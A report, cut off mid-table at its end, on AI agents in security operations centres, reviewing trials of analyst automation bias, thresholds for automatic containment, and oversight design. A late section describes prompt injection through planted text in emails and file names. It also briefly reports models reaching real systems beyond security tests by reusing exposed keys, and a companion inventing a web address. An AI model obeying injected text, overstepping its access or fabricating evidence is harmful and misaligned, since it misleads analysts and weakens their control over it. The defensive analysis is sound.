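*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent meant to be easy to check. During a 14-month study, two doctoral students worked as Tier 1 analysts at a large university's SOC and designed the agent, which they call a companion, around that work. It searches the SIEM, looks up outside addresses in reputation services, identifies the machine and its owner, and drafts a report in the SOC's usual format. It runs on the SOC's own hardware and can read data but not change anything. An analyst still closes each ticket and is responsible for the decision.

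For the last four months of the study, experienced analysts could choose whether to use the companion. In the first four weeks, they used it for only 1.4% of tickets. It presented its lookup results as text, and although the text was accurate, analysts didn't want to rely on it. One insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. Analysts always included screenshots of the lookup services in their own reports, so the researchers had the software capture the page behind each lookup. In the last four weeks, analysts used the companion for 47.9% of tickets.

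The screenshots work because the language model can't produce them. A model can make up a sentence about what a reputation service found that looks just like a true one. Separate software opens the service's actual page and takes the screenshot, so the analyst can quickly confirm the result and attach the screenshot to the ticket. Other things also changed during those months, including how familiar the analysts were with the companion, so the screenshots may not explain all of the improvement.

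A real screenshot can also support a false conclusion. One detection rule's documentation linked to a known piece of malware as an example. The companion looked up that malware and reported it as though it were on the university's machine. The lookup was real, but nothing connected the malware to the machine. Analysts therefore have to check both that the evidence exists and that it relates to the case.

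Analysts could also rewrite the companion's instructions, including the order of its searches, when to abandon a line of inquiry and how to format the report. The researchers measured how much of each draft remained in the final report. Even a report written from scratch would score about 50% on this measure, because it mentions the same addresses and machines as the draft. The median was 98.2% with instructions that analysts had written and 69.8% with the original ones. Keen users were probably more likely to write their own instructions, which could account for some of the gap.

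### What the analysts kept and what they changed

Banstola and colleagues compared the companion's drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets from six analysts. The analysts reused at least part of the text in 91% of them, but kept the companion's verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. The headline figure of over 90% therefore measures how useful the evidence and wording were much more than whether analysts agreed with the companion.

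Most disagreements arose because analysts had information the companion lacked. The companion marked 40 tickets uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a type of encrypted tunnel that would look odd in many companies but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. No system the companion could search contained this fact, though an analyst could have added it to the instructions.

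The researchers see the edits as a sign that analysts didn't trust the companion blindly. They also mention that an analyst asked where a web address had come from and found that the companion had made it up. This is encouraging, but it was the only fabrication they found in the 108 tickets, so it is only one test of the analysts' vigilance.

Analysts often toned down the companion's warnings but rarely made them more severe, and the study's counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its harmless verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study can't show whether analysts would notice if the companion wrongly called an attack harmless.

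Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets, and the researchers estimate that the companion saved them 30–50% of their time. One said it halved the time, another put the saving at 40%, and the third said it saved ten minutes a ticket. No system had recorded how long tickets took without the companion, so the only baseline is what the analysts had estimated beforehand:

| Analyst | Tickets | Own estimate by hand | Median with the companion |
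|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 10–20 minutes | 9.9 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | about 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar | 7.6 minutes |
| A5 | 19 | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | 20.6 minutes |

The measured times include interruptions, which makes the companion look slower than it was. But the analysts chose which tickets to give it, and may have picked ones it handled well. For A5, the figures show a time saving only if most of the 19 tickets were complex. The results also come from one university, where the designers worked alongside the users and could fix whatever annoyed them. A SOC that buys a finished product may not get that kind of support.

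## What AI verdicts do to analysts' speed and errors

Banstola and colleagues couldn't tell whether analysts would notice a wrong verdict of "harmless". *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this by planting errors in a trial of a Microsoft agent that judges the suspicious emails employees report to their SOC. The trial gives unusually direct evidence of how a displayed verdict affects professional analysts, although Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

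### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

According to Microsoft, the agent normally closes a report that it judges to be a false alarm and leaves the case open for an analyst if it judges the email malicious. Bono wanted to know how this arrangement affects analysts' speed and accuracy, and whether they should also read the reports the agent closes.

The trial randomly divided 167 outside security analysts into three groups:

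- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The verdict group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open its written reasons. The emails it had called malicious came first.
- The ordering group (59) got the emails in the same order as the verdict group, but saw no verdicts and didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

Each analyst judged 25 emails from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders had found 11 of the 93 malicious. For each email, the analysts could look at screenshots, the full text, a list of links and disarmed attachments. They couldn't go back to change an answer.

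The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, which left no errors to study, so Bono reversed some of the verdicts. For example, Bono paired a malicious email posing as Microsoft 365 with the reasons the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each queue of 25 contained one malicious email labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious. The other 23 verdicts, on four malicious and 19 harmless emails, were correct. Bono told the verdict group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones were right, which was true of these queues.

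### Where the speed came from

The headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono calculated this by counting only the time they spent on flagged emails and assuming the agent had closed the rest. Nobody in the trial worked this way, because the verdict group read all 25 emails.

The control group's times show why automatically closing harmless reports saves so much time. These analysts took about 1.9 minutes on a malicious email and 2.4 minutes on a harmless one. (The paper labels the times as seconds, but only minutes make sense.) At those speeds, an analyst would need 234 minutes to review 100 reports with 12 malicious emails among them, and would spend 211 of those minutes on harmless emails. A perfect agent that closed the 88 harmless reports would save the analyst those 211 minutes.

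To separate this effect from the effect of the verdicts, Bono made the same calculation for the ordering group. Filtering the queue accounted for 83% of the gain, and seeing the verdicts and reasons for the other 17%. The result also depends on how common malicious emails are and how accurate the agent is:

| Malicious share of reports | Agent's precision and recall | Malicious emails found per minute, compared with control | Share of gain from filtering |
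|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The 6.5 figure assumes an agent that never errs. The agent made no errors on the 93 emails, but only 11 of those were malicious, and an agent that catches 76% of malicious emails would still catch all 11 about one time in 20. Bono says 80% is close to what Microsoft measures internally on large random samples. With 12% of reports malicious, 5.0 is therefore more realistic.

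The multiplier also rises as attacks get rarer, regardless of the agent's quality. In most organisations, more than 90% of reported emails are harmless, according to *Announcing Public Preview*, a post on a Microsoft blog (cristinadagamah, 2025). If 5% were malicious, Bono's formula would give a gain of about 16 times for a perfect agent, mainly because the control group would be reviewing even more harmless mail.

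A bigger problem is that the formula leaves out the agent's recall. It multiplies the agent's precision by the share of its correct warnings that analysts confirm, and divides by the time per flagged email. An agent that flagged only the most blatant phishing email of the day and closed everything else would score very well.

Microsoft's marketing misstated this result. *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (Pinkston, 2025), which announced the agent's general release, says the agent "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts". That would be impossible in this trial, because the control group already found 79% of the malicious emails. Finding all of them would have meant finding only about 1.3 times as many.

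When analysts read the whole queue, the agent saved little time. The verdict group averaged 50.5 minutes and the control group 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What analysts did with wrong verdicts

The share of wrong answers depended heavily on which way the agent had erred:

| Email and verdict | Wrong answers, verdict group | Wrong answers, control group |
|---|---|---|
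| Malicious, correctly flagged | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged (planted) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared (planted) | 46% | 17% |

The last row is the clearest evidence of automation bias in the trial. Each analyst saw one such email, so about 26 of the 56 analysts with the agent's verdict missed it, compared with about 9 of the 52 without the verdict. The difference is 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 12 to 46). Verdicts of "harmless" also helped by cutting false alarms on harmless mail from 35% to 14%.

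Bono argues that analysts did not rubber-stamp the malicious verdicts, because they were not significantly more likely than the control group to accept a planted false alarm and they spent 53% more time on malicious emails. The first point is fair but imprecise, because the data are compatible with an increase in acceptance of more than 20 percentage points. The second is weaker, because the extra time probably had more to do with the emails' position than with the verdicts. The verdict group met most of its malicious emails among the first five, when people are still getting used to a task, while the control group met them at random points. Bono's figures also imply that the ordering group, which saw no verdicts, spent around three and a half minutes on each correctly flagged email too, assuming it recognised about as many of them as the other groups did.

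The wrongly cleared email's position in the queue may also explain part of the 29-point gap. The verdict group saw it somewhere in a run of 20 otherwise harmless emails, so they may have stopped expecting attacks. The ordering group's error rate on that email would separate the effect of position from the effect of the verdict, but Bono doesn't report it. In a SOC the two effects would occur together anyway, because a queue of cleared emails contains few attacks.

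The pay scheme also gave analysts a reason to accept the agent's verdicts. Pay depended on speed and points, and a correct answer earned four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless email. When a harmless verdict is 95% likely to be right, answering "harmless" earns 0.95 points on average and answering "malicious" earns 0.2. An analyst who accepted all 25 verdicts without checking them would have scored 35 points out of 40. The verdict group's error rates imply that its analysts averaged about 33.

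So some of the apparent bias was a sensible response to the incentives, and analysts with more at stake might check more carefully. But these analysts knew that someone would score every answer and that one in 20 "harmless" verdicts was wrong, and an analyst at the end of a night shift has neither of these reasons to check.

### Whether anyone should read the harmless pile

Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent has cleared. They mostly agree with the agent, so the review takes time and adds little protection. Anyone who relies on human review as a safeguard could read the same result as a warning, because analysts who see the verdict first let through 46% of the agent's misses.

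These readings are compatible, but "adds little protection" goes too far. The analysts did catch the other 54% of the planted misses. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent has a precision and recall of 80%. It flags 120 emails, 24 of them wrongly, and clears 880, of which 24 are malicious. If the trial's error rates and reading times hold, the options compare as follows:

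| Who reads the 880 cleared emails | Malicious emails found (of 120) | False alarms among the cleared emails | Extra reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 97 | about 120 | 26 hours |
| Analysts who don't see the verdict | 104 | about 300 | 35 hours |

With the verdict shown, the review finds 13 more malicious emails, or one for every two hours of work. At $2 a minute, that is about $240 each, plus the cost of following up false alarms. Many organisations would pay this to stop a phishing attack. If the agent's recall were 99%, the same review would take about 40 hours to find each malicious email, and closing the pile unread would be much easier to justify. The choice therefore depends on the agent's recall in that organisation, which a test with 11 malicious emails can't establish.

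The trial's evidence that automatic closing does no harm is also weak. With the agent at 80%, recall was 79% in the control group and 70% under automatic closing. Adjusting for the analysts' experience shrank the gap to four points, which Bono describes as not statistically significant. But the estimate and its p-value of 0.497 imply a confidence interval from about 16 points worse to 8 points better. That is too wide to show whether recall stayed within three points of manual work, which was one of the trial's research questions.

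If the agent closes emails automatically, it misses 20% of the malicious ones, and analysts then reject 12% of its correct warnings. Having analysts work with the agent reduced false alarms but did not improve recall. When the verdict group read every email, it found about 81% of the malicious ones, about the same as the agent or the control group alone.

Real reviewers might do worse than the table suggests, because people miss rare things more often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* calls this the prevalence effect and cites a simulated baggage check in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. People also miss a larger share of email attacks when 1% of messages are attacks than when 20% are. In the example, fewer than 3% of the cleared emails are malicious. As the agent improves, that share falls and the reviewer becomes less likely to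 notice the remaining attacks.

Microsoft has since extended the agent, in a preview version, to some cloud and identity alerts, including one for password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts). Bono's trial did not cover these alerts. A reported email contains much of the evidence an analyst needs, whereas judging a login alert may require logs and knowledge of the organisation. Analysts can teach the agent by correcting its verdicts, but so far only for email.

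### How general the effect is

Automation bias is well documented outside security, though its size varies a lot. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an AI-assisted labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. Checking an AI's verdict that an alert is harmless also takes extra effort, since an analyst can accept it with one click.

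Professionals doing their own jobs may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it, or none. Bono's analysts were professionals judging real emails, so the 46% is harder to dismiss, even if the pay scheme encouraged speed.

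People follow advice more readily when it is worded confidently. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 people who were not professional analysts. They judged emails or network traffic, with a chatbot's help either at first or later. In the email task, the odds that users would follow the chatbot were nearly five times as high when it gave a definite answer. Across both tasks, users changed a wrong answer to match good advice 28 times, changed a right answer to match bad advice 8 times, and ignored good advice 14 times.

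Advice therefore did more good than harm here, and under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. In the traffic task, users alone caught 59% of intrusions and the chatbot, GPT-4, caught 50%, but together they caught 75%. Microsoft's trial did not show this improvement in recall. The improvement may partly reflect practice, because everyone did the traffic task alone first. Each person also judged only four samples.

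Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations who work in SOCs and had used language models. The interviewees had become less worried about false alarms and more worried that analysts would miss attacks by relying too much on the model. Most rejected language models for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis, but they were keen to use them for other work and felt they had little choice because of competition.

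Evidence on whether human review works is scarce. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI for investigators, calls human oversight the most often proposed and least evaluated part of responsible use. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a very small test in which expert reviewers accepted fake threat reports as often as authentic ones.

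### The Cloud Security Alliance study

A second randomised trial also found large gains in speed, but it provides less evidence about errors. For *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, had 148 people investigate two simulated alerts, one about a cloud storage folder and one about failed logins. Some used Dropzone AI's investigation agent, while the others used ordinary tools. The group with the agent finished the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster.

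The reported accuracy figures conflict. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) puts accuracy on the storage alert at 97% with the agent and 68% without, and on the login alert at 85% and 63%, for gains of 29 and 22 points. The press release, Cloud Security Alliance (2025), gives the same two gains but swaps the alerts. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) lists accuracy without the agent as 86% and 81%, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points. With 148 people split between two groups, a four-point gain could easily be due to chance.

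The association also reports that the completeness of investigations fell by 29% between the first alert and the second without the agent, and by 16% with it. It interprets the smaller drop as a sign that the agent protected analysts from fatigue, but two alerts are much less work than a full shift, and the second may have been harder to investigate fully.

Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, which Virtualization Review takes as a sign that the gains did not come from over-reliance. The ratings are at least as good a sign that confidence doesn't track accuracy, since the group without the agent was just as confident despite being wrong about a third of the time, by the association's figures. Detecting over-reliance requires cases where the AI is wrong, like those Bono planted.

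Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the association and supported the study. The association says that its own staff analysed the data and that the company had no influence on the content.

### Editing a draft at Google

Editing an AI's text may keep people more alert than approving its verdict, because editing requires them to read the text. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied summaries of 50 real incidents with 18 of Google's security analysts. The summaries go to managers, auditors and lawyers, so a wrong detail can have legal consequences.

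Analysts preferred the original human summaries to unedited ones by Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, in 61% of 211 comparisons. They found factual errors in the AI summary in 42% of the comparisons and missing details in 35%, but criticised the facts in human summaries in only 4% of cases. One AI summary included an invented project owner who was "working to improve security measures".

Almost the same group of analysts then edited AI drafts about incidents they hadn't yet seen, changing a median of 27% of the text. Two other analysts preferred the edited versions to the original human summaries in 77% of comparisons. This may be partly because the originals were shorter and their writers had less time while handling live incidents. A comparison with the summaries that analysts wrote from scratch during the experiment would have been fairer.

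Editing a draft summary took 250 seconds on average and writing one from scratch took 310, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Reading up on an unfamiliar incident probably took much of the time in both cases. One analyst said that a draft with invented facts took longer to fix than writing a new summary. Another valued writing summaries because it made them check one last time that the whole investigation made sense.

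The analysts reported making at least one factual correction in 59% of the drafts, so they did not accept them blindly. Nobody counted the errors they missed, and Kramer and colleagues warn that tired analysts may let some through.

### Designs that might reduce automation bias

One remedy is to make analysts commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Researchers call designs of this kind cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, mostly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

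None of those experiments used security alerts, but Bono's control group gives a rough idea of how much slower and less accurate analysts might be when they judge first without a verdict. Analysts without a verdict took a third longer over harmless emails than those with one, and raised two and a half times as many false alarms on them. A SOC could hardly do this for every alert, but it could reserve the first judgement for alerts where a miss would do serious damage, such as those about administrator accounts.

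Another option is to show evidence without a verdict. The ContextBuddy tool did this by displaying evidence for and against each type of attack, and it improved accuracy on a security task among people without SOC experience. However, nobody compared it with the same display plus a verdict.

Making verdicts easier to check should also help. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. The university companion's screenshots fit this pattern. When the AI judges an email harmless, the equivalent might be to show the sender's actual domain next to the one the organisation normally deals with.

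Telling analysts how accurate the system is may help less than hoped. Bono's verdict group had accurate figures and still missed nearly half of the planted attacks. Banstola and colleagues briefed their analysts on the companion's limits but didn't test the briefing's effect. An average accuracy of 95% also doesn't help an analyst find the one verdict in 20 that is wrong. A separate probability for each email would help more if these probabilities were well calibrated.

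SOCs could also plant test cases among real alerts, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans. The evidence that this keeps people alert is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt that tested seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

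Planted cases are still useful for measurement, even if they don't make anyone more vigilant. A SOC can show its analysts 50 staged attacks over several months, each wrongly labeled harmless, to estimate how often they let such attacks through. If they miss 23, as Bono's results would suggest, their review isn't a reliable second check.

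## When the system acts before a person has looked

Planted test cases can show whether analysts catch a wrong verdict, but only where an analyst reads the verdict before the system acts. Some systems end a session, isolate a machine or block an address as soon as an alert comes in, and an analyst finds out afterwards.

### The case for acting at once

An intruder can do a lot of damage while an alert waits in a queue. The hacked server at the supercomputing centre set off alerts for three and a half hours before an analyst cut it off, which software could have done within seconds.

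Attackers are also getting faster. In 2023, a British military research programme expected that in 10 to 15 years attacks would be too fast and numerous for people to manage alone (Revell, 2023, *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*). In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform both attack and defence much sooner, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*).

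On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026)). The NCSC found that attackers combine cheap AI models with hacking software designed for authorised security tests. This software is faster and more thorough than people working without it, and it learns from failures at once. In minutes, it can find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A week later, the NCSC told IT teams to install security updates within hours, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute had built (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026)).

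This supports automatic response only up to a point. The NCSC also says that the attacks exploit no new weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them, so removing forgotten keys should come before buying a system that reacts to their theft. The attacks are noisy and easy to detect, at least for now, so if an attack is fast, the weakness is the delay while the system waits for an analyst.

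In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why defenders can't simply match attackers' use of AI (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but defenders act on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Company directors would see little difference between that outage and one caused by an attack, Chismon wrote, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". Software can also detect whether a break-in worked, but often can't detect whether a defensive action helped.

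Chismon concluded that organisations can't yet rely on AI agents for defence. The NCSC is nevertheless planning Cyber Shield, a national system of such agents that would include automated blocking (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*). These positions are compatible because the agency still treats safe autonomous action as a research problem.

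### Why each action needs its own threshold

The basic cost rule also works for automatic action, where the choice is between acting now and waiting for an analyst. F becomes the cost of taking the action against a harmless user or machine, and W, the damage that the action would prevent during the wait, replaces the cost of a miss. Acting now is cheaper when:

p > F / (F + W)

The table shows the result for three actions with invented costs. The last column assumes that damage builds up evenly, so a five-minute wait allows a sixth as much damage as a 30-minute wait.

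| Action | Cost if harmless (F) | Damage prevented in a 30-minute wait (W) | Threshold, 30-minute wait | Threshold, 5-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a login session | $5 | $1,000 | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Isolate a laptop | $300 | $6,000 | 4.8% | 23% |
| Stop a production server | $80,000 | $20,000 | 80% | 96% |

No single threshold suits all three actions. At 5%, the system would stop the server on alerts that are wrong 19 times out of 20. At 80%, it would leave many hijacked sessions open to spare employees a second login.

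The right threshold also depends on how soon an analyst would look at the alert. It should be lower at three in the morning than at noon in a well-staffed SOC. It should also be lower for faster attackers, because they do more damage during the wait, unless they finish before even the software can react.

The choice of action matters a lot for an agent like AIDA, which would escalate about 97 attack alerts and 11,700 harmless ones per million alerts at a base rate of 0.01%. Ending a session after each escalation would cost about $58,500 in needless logins and prevent up to $97,000 in damage. Isolating a laptop each time would cost $3.5 million and prevent at most $582,000. (Several alerts often come from one intruder, so the real savings would be smaller.)

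The NCSC suggests judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A cost per mistake captures impact and criticality fairly well, but it can miss the other three:

- **Reach.** The formula counts mistakes one at a time. If a faulty rule isolates 2,000 laptops at once, the damage will probably exceed 2,000 × $300, because whole departments stop working and the help desk can't cope.
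- **Predictability.** Stopping a server may break other systems that nobody knew depended on it, so the $80,000 is much less certain than the $5.
- **Reversibility.** A mistaken isolation costs more the longer it lasts. A laptop isolated on Friday night may cost nothing until Monday, while a deleted file may be gone for good.

### Graded authority

A sensible design therefore gives the system different powers for different actions. NCSC guidance reported by DIGIT recommends deciding first how much autonomy an agent actually needs, since the potential harm grows with it. A policy for the three actions might look like this:

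| Authority | Action | Limits | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | End a session and require a new login | 50 an hour | The user logs in again |
| Act, then call an analyst | Isolate an employee's laptop | 10 an hour; no protected laptops | An analyst confirms or releases it within two hours |
| Propose only | Stop a production server | An analyst and the server's owner must agree | The owner restarts it from a written plan |

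For the sign-in from Warsaw, the system would end the session and ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from the employee's phone. This delays an employee on the company VPN by a minute but keeps out a thief who has only the password. The result also helps the investigation, because a sign-in that passes the second check is less likely to be an attack, though a thief may have stolen the phone too.

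Hourly limits on automated actions keep one bad rule from disabling a company. These limits matter more as systems get faster, because problems are harder to spot when the system acts faster than people can review. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* also highlights this risk.

Protected assets are machines that the system may never act on without a person's approval, such as the servers that handle everyone's logins or the computers that run a hospital ward. An intruder who learns which machines are protected will prefer to attack them. The system should therefore call a person immediately when it suspects an intrusion on one of these machines, which only works if somebody answers.

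Automatically undoing an action also carries risk. If the system reconnects an isolated laptop because nobody reviewed it within two hours, and the alert was right, the intruder is back on the network. When the two hours are up, the system must choose again between isolating the laptop and connecting it, and the likely harm from each option has changed, so one fixed rule won't suit every machine. It could reconnect a laptop whose alert barely passed the threshold, and keep one with a higher-scoring alert isolated while it calls the on-call manager.

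Some actions cannot be fully undone. Switching off a machine erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of the malware, while isolating it from the network preserves that evidence.

The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, recommends introducing AI agents step by step. A SOC could begin by letting the system propose isolations without carrying them out. If analysts confirm 20 of the first 100 proposals, the true share is probably between 13% and 29%, well above the 4.8% threshold. Proposals to stop a production server will probably be too rare to test this way, which is another reason to leave that decision to people.

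### C-MADF

A policy can also send a case to a person when two parts of the system disagree. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built this into a system called C-MADF (Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework). It works in four steps:

1. The system learns a causal model from past logs. It starts by linking every pair of measurements, then removes a link if a statistical test finds the two independent once it accounts for other measurements.
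2. It combines this model with a predefined list of investigation stages to produce a map of allowed steps. For example, it can't jump from the first alert to "threat mitigated" without gathering evidence in between.
3. Two neural networks, the "Blue" and "Red" agents, score the allowed steps. In training, Blue earns rewards mainly for stopping threats and Red for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence.
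4. If the agents disagree too much, or an "explainability-transparency score" is too low, the case goes to a person.

The two agents' disagreement is measured by the distance between the probabilities they give each action. Suppose Blue gives a 70% probability to isolating a machine and 30% to gathering more evidence, while Red gives 10% and 90%. One distance measure the paper suggests is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6. If the limit were 0.5, a person would decide.

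The explainability-transparency score combines measures of clarity, completeness and confidence that the software calculates from its own workings. It doesn't measure whether an analyst understands the explanation. The researchers report that the score rises when the agents agree, but this is partly because agreement is one of the score's inputs.

The C-MADF paper compares its system with three published detectors on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of smart-device traffic. It also tests the system with one part removed at a time.

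| System | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUGAT-LSTM (neural network) | 97.9% | 90.5% | 11.2% |
| BiLSTM (neural network) | 98.2% | 91.5% | 9.7% |
| Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost | 98.5% | 94.1% | 8.4% |
| C-MADF | 99.7% | 96.1% | 1.8% |
| C-MADF without the causal model | 90.3% | 95.9% | 59.4% |
| C-MADF without Red | 96.3% | 96.3% | 21.2% |
| C-MADF without Blue | 95.7% | 97.2% | 25.1% |

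A fall from 8.4% to 1.8% is a large improvement, but the 99.7% precision depends heavily on the share of attacks in the test data. The figures imply that about 85% of the test cases were attacks. If one case in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 5%. Under the invented costs, that is just high enough to justify isolating a laptop and far too low to justify stopping a server.

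The results of removing each part are harder to explain. All three reduced versions raised more false alarms than the ordinary detectors. Removing Blue increased the false alarm rate from 1.8% to 25.1%, although one would expect fewer false alarms with only the cautious agent left. Zhang and colleagues say this result highlights Blue's role in keeping the system sensitive to attacks, but recall was slightly higher without Blue. The parts may work well only in combination, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain why.

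The test also measured only how well C-MADF sorted recorded traffic into attacks and harmless activity. C-MADF never isolated a machine that somebody was using. The results don't include the share of cases that went to a person, so they can't show how much work the disagreement rule would create for analysts.

Zhang and colleagues present their results as support for a design principle, not as evidence that the system is ready to deploy. They say the system still needs validation with production logs and staged attacks. They also warn that disagreement reveals nothing when both agents have the same blind spot. AIDA had this problem when its Adversary and Judge both accepted a wrong dismissal.

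### What vendors offer

Companies already sell automatic containment. Blackpoint Cyber says its agent automatically contains "high-confidence" identity threats in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace (SecurityInfoWatch, *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response*, 2026). Darktrace, which sells AI security products, says containment at machine speed is critical but warns that too much automation and misplaced trust can become security risks themselves.

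These are vendors' statements, not test results. A buyer should ask what probability "high confidence" stands for, how often alerts at that level have been right on networks like the buyer's, and what action the system takes in response. Identity threats are a reasonable place to start with automatic action, because staff can usually unlock an account within minutes. But some accounts belong to software, and locking the one that runs nightly backups could do more harm than locking out an employee.

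### Turning automatic action against its owner

All the thresholds so far rest on the assumption that false alarms are accidental. An attacker who knows how the system reacts can cause them on purpose and choose which machine they affect. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate may then be wrong every time about that machine.

Attackers can manipulate a system that responds to intrusions automatically in three general ways. They can flood it with suspicious activity, so that it disables many harmless machines or analysts lose track of the real attack. They can make a harmless machine look hostile or their own activity look routine. They can also plant text in the web requests, file names and emails that the system reads as evidence. A language model may follow instructions hidden in such text, an attack called prompt injection. Information Security Buzz lists prompt injection among the NCSC's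 concerns about AI agents, along with impersonation, misuse of privileges and failures that spread from one system to another.

Hourly limits reduce the damage from flooding. If an attacker could trigger the isolation of 2,000 laptops at $300 each, the loss would be at least $600,000. With a limit of ten isolations an hour, it would be $3,000 in the first hour, by which time an analyst should have noticed. But an attacker could use up the ten isolations with decoys before starting the real attack. Once the system reaches its limit, it should call a person and rank the remaining cases by expected loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar limit on how many cases reach each analyst, with less risky ones left for later review. An attacker could exploit that limit too, by creating enough urgent-looking cases to delay a quieter one.

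Requiring two independent sources of evidence makes imitation harder. Suppose records from the laptop and records from the network each reveal 90% of attacks and each wrongly flag 1% of harmless laptops. If their errors are unrelated, requiring both would catch 81% of attacks and wrongly isolate one harmless laptop in 10,000. In practice, a large backup may look odd in both records, so false alarms would fall by less. An intruder who controls the laptop can also falsify its records, but not necessarily those of a separate network sensor. C-MADF's design similarly assumes that at least one trustworthy source survives the attack, and also that the attacker can't tamper with the defence system itself.

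The safest defense against prompt injection is to keep the language model from acting directly. The model can fill in a short form with the machine, the proposed action and the supporting records, and ordinary software can check the form against the allowed actions, protected assets and hourly limits. Hidden text could still lead the model to propose isolating a machine it shouldn't, but the text couldn't raise the hourly limits or stop a protected server. The same checks should cover closing an alert, because an attacker may want the system to do nothing.

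An agent can also overstep without an attacker's help. Martin reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. The NCSC guidance that CyberMaterial summarises recommends giving agents only the access they need, for the shortest possible time, through credentials that staff can revoke. It also says an organisation should decide before deployment who has the authority to shut the agent down. That person needs a shutdown method that doesn't depend on the agent or on any machine the agent can isolate.

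## What an audit record must hold and who answers for the decision

An organisation may have to explain a decision months after an AI system made it. If a company discovers an intruder in June, its managers will ask why the system closed the first alert in March. By then, the company may have deleted the raw logs, the supplier may have replaced the model, and the analyst on duty may have left. The explanation then depends on what the SOC stored in March.

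### A record of one closed alert

A reviewer needs the alert and the data behind it, every search and its result, and the version of anything that could have changed the outcome. The reviewer also needs the score and threshold, the stated reasons, the action, and whatever a person changed. Here is an invented record for the employee whose VPN exits in Warsaw:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number and writer | 48,213; SOC logging service, 14 October 2026, 10:00:41 |
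| Alert | Impossible travel: user m.costa, Lisbon 09:02, Warsaw 09:42 |
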